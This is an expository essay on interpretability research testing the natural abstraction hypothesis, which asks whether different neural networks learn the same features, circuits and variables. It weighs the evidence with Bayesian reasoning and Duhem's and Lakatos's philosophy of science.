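Researchers can match features from two networks by checking whether the features respond strongly to the same words in the same texts, even if the networks use different axes. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched features this way between Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M. Pythia is a transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position in a text can draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba instead compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size.

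They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose strength correlated with it most closely:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \operatorname{corr}\!\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right).$$

Here $v_i^{\text{Pythia}}$ lists the strength of feature $i$ on every token. For comparison, the paper repeated the procedure with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new dictionaries for the original Pythia.

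| What the Pythia features are compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same network | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appeared when only the dictionaries changed, which is consistent with the mismatches that Paulo and Belrose found. Changing the network's seed lowered the average correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only 0.02 more. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in Pythia's layer 6 usually matched one near Mamba's layer 12.

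This is fairly strong evidence that architecture has little effect on the features that dictionaries find. It is weaker evidence for shared abstractions, because the features that matched best were the simplest. Those with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a word ending or punctuation mark, while more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two models divide text into tokens in the same way, and Heap and colleagues showed that even random networks have features for individual tokens. Part of the agreement may therefore come from this shared vocabulary, and the comparison with neurons doesn't rule that out. Both models were also trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't test whether features would match between models trained on different data.

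*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* reports a much more extreme result for Mamba 130M and the smaller Pythia 70M. It measures Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on which both features in a pair are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Over 10 million tokens, 99.98% of Mamba features had overlaps towards the upper end of the scale. How to interpret this depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features have an expected overlap of about 0.005 if each is active on 1% of tokens, but 0.82 if each is active on 90%. The paper calls its support for universality preliminary.

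### Do matched features have the same relations?

Features in two networks could be active on the same words but arranged quite differently. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features by activity, then compared the directions of the paired features. The pairing didn't use the directions, so any agreement between the directions was new information.

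They used two scores to measure how similar the networks' feature spaces are. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the least important directions in each space, then looks for linear combinations of the remaining coordinates that correlate across the paired features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether pairs of features that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. They then recalculated both scores with the features paired at random to see what scores would arise by chance.

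For matched features from middle layers of the language models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA, which allows for linear maps between the networks, was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. RSA, which requires distances between features to match, was 0.195, against 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but the networks agreed much better on SVCCA. Groups of related features were also similar across networks. For 24 pairs of features about emotions in Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were shuffled. The result for features about countries was not statistically significant in one comparison of Gemma models.

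These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common among their most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually only 10–30% of pairs remained, and in a comparison of two Llama models only 7% did. This filtering is reasonable for testing whether shared features have a common arrangement, but it doesn't show how many features are shared, which matters more for the convergence claim.

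### Fitting a map between networks

Another approach is to run the same text through both networks and fit a transformation that turns one network's activation vectors into the other's. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 for language models of different sizes, using a linear map plus a shift. They then used a small model's dictionary as the starting point for a large model's, which saved much of the computation needed to train it.

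In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann compared nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds, using only rotations to align their activations. Without rotation, a dictionary from one copy reconstructed the others' activations badly, and in most layers it did worse than always guessing the average activation. After he rotated another copy's activations to fit the first copy's, the same dictionary explained 85–99% of their variance. The fitted rotations looked like random ones, as one would expect if each network's axes were arbitrary.

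Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this. He trained a separate dictionary on each copy and compared their feature directions without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91–0.93. But if the networks' axes differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should differ by that rotation too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones typically has a cosine of about 0.16.

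The dictionaries may have matched because they started from the same random weights and their directions moved little during training. Neither the paper nor McCann's post about it, *Features of SAEs are universal*, states whether the starting weights were the same. Until someone checks, the high cosines are no evidence that the copies learned the same features. Retraining the dictionaries from different starting weights would show whether shared starting weights caused the match.

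The success of the rotated dictionaries is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a much smaller network that McCann trained to match brackets, a dictionary explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A dictionary that can reconstruct noise could reconstruct another network's activations without having the right features. His comparison of when features are active is better evidence. After rotation, a feature's activity on one copy had an average correlation of 0.25–0.44 with its activity on another, depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.08 before rotation. So rotation recovers something the networks have in common, but much less than the reconstruction figures suggest.

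McCann also tested steering vectors. Several copies of the bracket network shared their output weights, and a vector for nesting depth worked equally well on all of them, presumably because the shared weights fixed that direction. The Pythia copies shared no weights, and vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether they moved the opposite way. He predicts that rotating the vectors first would make them transfer properly, but reports no test of this.

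### One dictionary for several networks

The remaining approach avoids matching by training one dictionary on all the networks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision models. DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, SigLIP from matching images to text, and ViT from sorting images into classes. Because these models had different training objectives but similar inputs, they are a better test of the convergence claim than copies that differ only in their seed.

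Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the list of feature strengths is common to all. At every training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting strengths to reconstruct the activations of all three:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \left\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\!\left(A^{(i)}\right) D^{(j)} \right\rVert_F,$$

where $A^{(j)}$ holds the activations of model $j$, $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder of the chosen model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder of model $j$. Crosscoders are a related kind of joint dictionary, which researchers have used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

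The universal dictionary could reconstruct part of each model's activations from those of either other model. More than a thousand features were active about equally often in all three models. A stricter test is whether a feature is active in all three on the same part of the same image. This happened 50–80% of the time for about the hundred most important features, but the average was 27% of activations for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Some features were active only in DINOv2, including several for perspective and depth.

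A joint dictionary can overstate how much networks share, because its training rewards features that help reconstruct the activations of all of them. Suppose one network has a feature for beaches and another has one for the sea. Most photographs of beaches also show the sea, so a single joint feature can serve both networks fairly well, with a decoder direction for beaches in one and for the sea in the other. The two networks' different concepts then appear in the dictionary as one shared concept.

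Thasarathan and colleagues compared the universal features with ordinary dictionaries trained on each model alone. Only 23% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. There were no such matches for random vectors with the same mean and variance. The features most often active in all three models at once were more likely to have a counterpart, so the evidence for a common core is stronger than the overall figures suggest.

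They interpret the unmatched features as shared concepts that separate training had missed. The joint objective could also have created these features, or they could reflect the usual disagreement from retraining a dictionary. Matching two ordinary dictionaries of the same model under the same rule would measure the disagreement from retraining. To test the joint objective, one could train a joint dictionary on a real model and a model with random weights. Any features classified as shared between those two models would show how much apparent agreement the method produces by itself.

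## Circuits: same behaviour, different mechanisms

Unlike dictionaries and probes, which describe what a network represents, circuits describe how it computes. Researchers may analyse one network twice and get two different circuits, which shows that their method doesn't single out one answer. Two networks may also solve the same task by different mechanisms. Only this second kind of disagreement could count directly against natural abstractions, because it is a difference between the learners themselves.

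### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation of the network has to specify which gates it uses and which neurons implement them.

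One research strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept every remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each remaining neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations.

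The other strategy is to start with a formula and look for neurons that could implement its gates. To test a candidate assignment of gates to neurons, researchers run the network on one input, overwrite the chosen neurons with their activations from another input, and check that the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas, but 159 assignments passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

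One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of its two inputs, A and B, that are 1. If we treat any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B", but with a cutoff of 1.5 it computes "A and B". Méloux and colleagues would treat these as incompatible explanations, but both partially describe a neuron that counts its active inputs. Some of the 45,500 explanations may therefore conflict less than their number suggests.

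As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations under the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

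Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For anyone who wants a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component left out.

### Different connections, same computation

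Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract several and test whether they are interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using repeated runs on common, rare and mixed tokens. The extraction algorithm removes connections when doing so has little effect.

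The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, circuits from two runs on tokens of similar frequency shared only 39% of their combined connections, hardly more than the 37% for runs on tokens of different frequencies. In the smallest model, both figures were above 75%. But circuits from repeated runs performed equally well on each other's test data. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range.

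In all but the smallest model, the connections that the algorithm selected for at least three of the five kinds of input were enough for nearly full accuracy. The connections it selected for all five were not enough, and in the largest model they retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has several routes for the same information, and that small differences in the inputs determine which route the algorithm keeps.

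To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the text after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after another. The tests correctly identified two mechanisms. The study didn't look for differences between positions in the text or between features within a component, so it may have missed specialisation at those levels.

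*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that circuits found through different but defensible choices of analysis are not functionally interchangeable. A difference in the list of connections therefore doesn't settle whether two circuits share a mechanism.

Agreement also depends on the size of the parts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran circuit discovery five times on a model of protein sequences. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, were more consistent across runs than individual neurons. Of the heads that appeared in any circuit, 83% appeared in at least four, compared with 36% of neurons. Some circuits are stable even at the level of connections. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things overlapped by 80–100% across three runs.

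In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps to answer. To answer "Scar" to one of them, the model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model favour the intermediate answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause the switch. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

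He also found that neurons can matter without representing anything specific to the question. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because these neurons were about equally active on every question. Listing the components a task depends on therefore doesn't identify the concepts involved.

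### Addition on a clock face

To find out whether two networks use different mechanisms, researchers need a task they understand completely. They often use modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. With $n=12$, this is addition on a clock face, so $9+5=2$.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solves this task. The algorithm they described has three steps:

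1. Place each number on a circle, at the angle $2\pi f a/n$. The whole number $f$ is called the frequency. With $f=1$ and $n=12$, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.
2. Add the angles. Here they total 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60. The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it has to multiply them, using identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
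3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi f(a+b-c)/n)$. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The gap of 0.13 is small, so networks use several frequencies and add the scores. At $f=5$, each step is 150 degrees and the neighbours score −0.87. When the scores for both frequencies are added, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in each network. The circular arrangement is common, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found it.

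Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues described a second mechanism in *The Clock and the Pizza*. A "clock" network adds the angles as above. A "pizza" network takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires no multiplication. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is halfway between the centre and the rim, at 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is on the rim at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

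Unlike the clock method, the midpoint method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which belongs to no slice. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network needs other frequencies to handle them.

Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm. Some networks contained both. Networks trained on the same data thus appeared to learn different mechanisms depending on a detail of the architecture.

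### From clocks to permutations

Modular addition is a special case of group composition. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing one operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, as do the ways of reordering a list. The network receives two operations and has to output the single operation equivalent to doing both.

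In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn to represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For the clock, adding 5 corresponds to the matrix for a rotation by 150 degrees. Mathematicians have a complete list of the basic matrix representations for each group. The networks learned representations from this list, but which ones varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as mixed evidence for universality, since they could predict the family of solutions but not which ones a given network would learn.

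Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and described a different mechanism, based on cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all reorderings that move the first item to third place. The network tests which of these sets the answer belongs to, until only one reordering is left. Because the training conditions were the same, the two analyses may be disagreeing about the same kind of network rather than describing two different kinds.

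### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all use one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one solve a problem about remainders by splitting it into smaller ones. For example, one can find $9+5$ on a 12-hour clock by dividing 14 by 3 and by 4. The remainder is 2 both times, so the answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves those two remainders.

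A network can do this with frequencies. At $f=3$, each step is 90 degrees, so numbers that differ by 4 land on the same point, which gives the remainder after division by 4. At $f=4$, the point gives the remainder after division by 3. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, because no two numbers land on the same point. But some land close together, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each neuron is active only when the answer belongs to its group, and with several frequencies combined, one answer scores well above the rest.

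Their theory predicts how many frequencies this takes. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other answer by more than 10% of the correct answer's score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in the simplest design, which has one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the inputs. In that design, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus.

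In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that clocks and pizzas differ even at a lower level. They took two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a clock and one as a pizza, grouped the neurons of the first hidden layer by frequency, and plotted each group's activity. Both networks showed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance, as expected if both added the two points as vectors. They conclude that the clock mechanism is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

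They did find a real difference in networks that receive the two embedded numbers side by side, without adding them first. Such a network represents the numbers on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions. Adding the two points maps the torus linearly to the disc, but no linear map turns the disc back into the torus.

Whether these networks agree therefore depends on what one compares:

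| What one compares | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The frequencies | No, they vary from network to network |
| The shape of the first hidden layer | Yes for clocks and pizzas, but not for the network with separate inputs |
| The abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The answers | Yes, for any networks that solve the task |

The networks trivially agree on the answers, but they didn't have to agree on the abstract algorithm. A network could have memorised all the answers in a table instead of using a logarithmic number of frequencies. However, a sufficiently abstract description will make almost any two solutions look alike, so the claim that the networks share an algorithm is only as strong as its predictions about their internals.

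### The same skull from two very different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence of real divergence. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates as its only input and returns the pixel's colour, so a single picture can show a neuron's activity on every possible input.

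The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of random variations. For the second, Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the skull. The two final images are practically identical.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas such changes in the trained network produce meaningless distortions.

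Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that standard training tends to produce such representations, possibly in large language models too.

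One objection is that a rotation might hide the trained network's order, as happens when two networks store the same features along different axes. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

A more serious limitation is that each network learned a single image. A natural latent explains why different parts of the world vary together, but in a single fixed image nothing varies. With many skulls of different widths, one could estimate the width from either half, and a network that predicted one half from the other would need to know the width. With only one skull, the network can treat the two halves as unrelated and still make no errors. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore doesn't predict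 that it will learn symmetry.

Human taste may have helped put human concepts into the Picbreeder network, so it isn't a clear case of a learner discovering symmetry by itself, either. People chose which images survived, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull. In an earlier study, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human guidance.

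The evidence from large models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times for chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that it used separate mechanisms for the two cases. However, a single adding mechanism could also fail if it received poor inputs for animals from the rest of the network. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its mechanisms may have merged or it may have had more of them. They suggest training networks on two skulls, then four, and eventually on vast numbers, to find out whether more data leads to unified representations.

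### Circuits across training, scale and seeds

Language models learn from far more varied data than one image, so they are a better test of whether mechanisms converge. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task is the GPT-2 example from earlier, in which a sentence mentions John twice and Mary once, and the model has to name Mary as the one who gets the drink.

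The circuit for this task has three stages. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, a second group uses this to steer later heads away from "John", and a third group raises the probability of "Mary" or lowers that of "John". In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in the third group stopped copying names partway through training. In a circuit for a different task, one head lost its function while another took it over. The models' performance remained stable. Each of the three stages generally accounted for over half of the effect that Tigges and colleagues measured, throughout training and in larger models.

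Tigges and colleagues therefore conclude that the algorithm persists even when its components change. The models differed slightly, since the 160-million-parameter one lacked a type of head that the others used. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms. All the models came from one family and had the same training data, so the result provides little evidence about learners with different experience.

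Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested the effect of the random seed. They trained 26 small transformer designs from scratch, most of them 50 times, and matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. Heads counted as similar if they attended to the same words. In one eight-layer design, average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle-layer heads were generally the least stable, and in later layers the unstable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions.

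The residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, was more stable across copies than the heads. This would make sense if different heads contributed to much the same overall representation. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Changing the training method to keep weights smaller also made heads more stable in the deeper models, without noticeably affecting performance. Some of the disagreement between copies therefore comes from how researchers train networks rather than from the task or the data.

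Larger-scale structure may be more consistent. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the parts of a small language model respond to different kinds of token, and reports very similar overall patterns across four seeds.

### Variables and algorithms

Natural abstractions are variables in the world, such as the temperature of a gas, whereas a circuit is a way of computing something. Two people can agree on the temperature of a room even if one reads a mercury thermometer and the other measures infrared radiation. Likewise, two networks can track the same variable with different algorithms, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't rule this out.

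Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello as a case of fractured representation, because it relies on many narrow rules, each for a specific arrangement of pieces, where a person would apply a few general ones. But researchers have also found that the network's activations encode the state of the board, which human players also track. Together, these findings are evidence that the network shares a concept with human players but uses a different mechanism.

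The same distinction affects how to interpret the modular addition results. If $n$ is prime, the angle at any one frequency determines the sum completely. Two networks that use different frequencies therefore represent the same variable up to an invertible function, which is all that the natural latent theorem requires. If $n=12$, a single frequency may determine only part of the answer. One frequency may give the sum's remainder after division by 3 and another its remainder after division by 4, and neither remainder gives any information about the other. Individual parts of two networks can then represent different variables even though all the parts of each network together determine the same sum.

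Modular addition isn't a direct test of the hypothesis, though. The two inputs are chosen independently, so a natural latent has no dependence between them to explain, and knowing one input gives no information about the sum. The sum matters only because the task requires it, much like "top half" and "rim" in Harwood's pixel game. The experiments show how varied the mechanisms for computing a fixed variable can be, but not whether learners would arrive at the same variables if the task didn't specify them.

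Any two networks that solve a task perfectly have the same output, so a shared output doesn't establish that they track the same variables. The relevant variables are the intermediate ones, and researchers have to intervene to find them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary inputs but respond differently to interventions. For the sentence about John and Mary, a researcher could change the part of the activations that encodes which name is repeated and check whether the answer changes in the same way in both networks, whose circuits would not need to use the same heads.

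By this test, the two skull networks differ in their variables as well as their algorithms. One has an adjustable quantity for how far the mouth is open, and the other apparently doesn't. They are the strongest of these cases against convergence, but the mouth never moved in the training data, which could explain the missing variable. The experiment with many skulls would rule out that explanation. If networks trained on skulls with varying mouths could draw or predict new skulls accurately but still lacked any variable for the opening, that would count against the hypothesis. If they had the variable but computed it with a disorganized set of separate mechanisms, that would count only against the idea that learners also share their circuits.

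## How much disagreement should change belief

Two dictionaries of one network can disagree, and so can two networks that draw the same skull, but these cases don't count equally against natural abstractions. The likelihood ratio measures how much each one counts. Write $H$ for the natural abstraction hypothesis, in Wentworth's version about generally capable learners, and $D$ for an observed disagreement. The ratio compares how probable the disagreement is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

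$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

If the ratio is 1, the disagreement is no evidence either way. The further it falls below 1, the more the disagreement counts against the hypothesis.

### Two tests from even odds

Suppose someone thinks the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. The probabilities in these examples are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

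In a seed test, a researcher trains two dictionaries on one network and finds that they share fewer than half of their features. Spare capacity or a free choice of axes could easily cause this whatever the network has learned, so we assign the result a probability of 0.90 if the natural abstractions hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the network may have less definite concepts for a dictionary to find, so we assign a probability of 0.95. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.95, which lowers belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 48.6%.

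In a cross-network test, the researcher compares two capable networks that learned separately about the same world. The tool has already recovered concepts that researchers planted in similar networks. A mismatch is now much more surprising if the hypothesis is true, so let its probability be 0.2 in that case and 0.8 if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is one quarter, so a mismatch moves the odds from 1:1 to 1:4 and lowers belief from 50% to 20%.

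People who start from different beliefs can use the same ratios. Someone who was 90% confident would still be 89.5% confident after the seed test, but only 69% confident after the cross-network test.

With the same numbers, agreement would have raised belief in the hypothesis. In the seed test, agreement has a probability of 0.10 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, so it would double the odds, raising belief from 50% to 67%. In the cross-network test, it would raise belief to 80%. Anyone who would have counted agreement as support must therefore count disagreement as at least slight evidence against the hypothesis.

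### What else a test assumes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments don't straightforwardly refute hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* explains. A hypothesis usually makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions. Newton's laws, for example, predict what an astronomer will see tonight only when combined with the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. If the prediction fails, at least one of the laws or assumptions is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

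A test of convergence relies on at least four auxiliary assumptions:

- The tool finds the concepts that are there. In the artificial data that Gerasimov and colleagues made, autoencoders often missed features that were.
- The matching criterion fits, so that it recognises one concept in two forms without confusing different concepts.
- The learners are capable enough to need the concepts. Many of the dictionary experiments used GPT-2 or small Pythia models, which are weak learners.
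- The learners see the same world. A photograph and its caption come from the same scene, but the caption leaves most of it out.

The probability of 0.2 in the cross-network test could come from doubts about these assumptions. Suppose each has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, so that all four hold about 80% of the time. If they do and the hypothesis is true, let disagreement have a probability of only 0.05. If any of them fails, let it have a probability of 0.8, the same as when the hypothesis is false. The total is

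$$P(D\mid H)=0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.8=0.20.$$

The strength of the test depends heavily on how far one can trust the assumptions:

| Chance that all four assumptions hold | Chance of disagreement if the hypothesis is true | Belief after disagreement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.05 | 6% |

If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 40% of the time. Better tools therefore make it easier to find evidence for or against the hypothesis.

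Philosophers dispute whether such calculations solve Duhem's problem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think no solution exists, and proposes a different Bayesian one. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach and argues that scientists often solve the problem in practice by testing auxiliary assumptions separately. Her approach works well here because a researcher can test a tool by planting known concepts, without first deciding how probable natural abstractions are.

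### Why repeating one tool adds little

Suppose a researcher repeats the seed test 95 times, as many comparisons as Gerasimov and colleagues made for each feature, and the dictionaries disagree every time. Multiplying the 95 ratios would reduce belief from 50% to about 0.6%. That reduction is too large, because all the dictionaries describe one network and come from one training procedure, so whatever made the first pair differ probably made the others differ too.

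The cross-network test shows how to count repeats properly. Before the test, there was a 20% chance that an auxiliary assumption failed. After one disagreement, that chance rises to 80% if the hypothesis is true, because a failed assumption is the likeliest explanation. If the researcher repeats the test with the same tool and the same flaw, a second disagreement has a probability of

$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.05=0.65.$$

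After one disagreement, the probability of a second if the hypothesis is true is close to the 0.8 expected if it is false, so the second disagreement lowers belief only from 20% to 17%. Repeating the same test can't lower belief below one in six, because repeats never rule out that the test itself is flawed. If the second disagreement came instead from a test whose flaws were independent of the first test's, belief would fall to 6%.

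Different tools can share the same flaws. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder and a linear probe all represent concepts as directions, so all three may describe a concept badly if the network stores it on a curve. Repeated runs are still useful as a baseline for comparing networks.

### When every failure has an excuse

The strongest reason to take disagreement seriously is that if no disagreement could count against natural abstractions, agreement couldn't support them either. Defenders of the hypothesis can blame the autoencoder when dictionaries differ and the labels when probes differ. When circuits differ, they can reply that the hypothesis is about variables, not algorithms. If two large networks had different concepts, they could say the networks weren't capable enough. Each answer may be correct, but if one is always available, no result is less probable under the hypothesis than under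 its denial, which makes every likelihood ratio 1.

Harwood made a similar complaint in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*. He said that when he pointed out that many systems don't share abstractions, people would agree, then move on to another part of the hypothesis without treating this as evidence against it. He asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. One commenter answered that he would count a lack of convergence between AI systems' concepts, understood as natural latents. That answer commits him to a test, but someone could still make the test meaningless by restricting which systems qualify until only near-copies remain.

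The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that protecting a theory in this way could be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he described research programmes as having a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures, or if the new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as new only if rival theories and common knowledge don't already imply it.

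A failed prediction can mean that the theory is wrong or that another assumption is, and astronomy has an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They then found Neptune close to the calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's theory later replaced.

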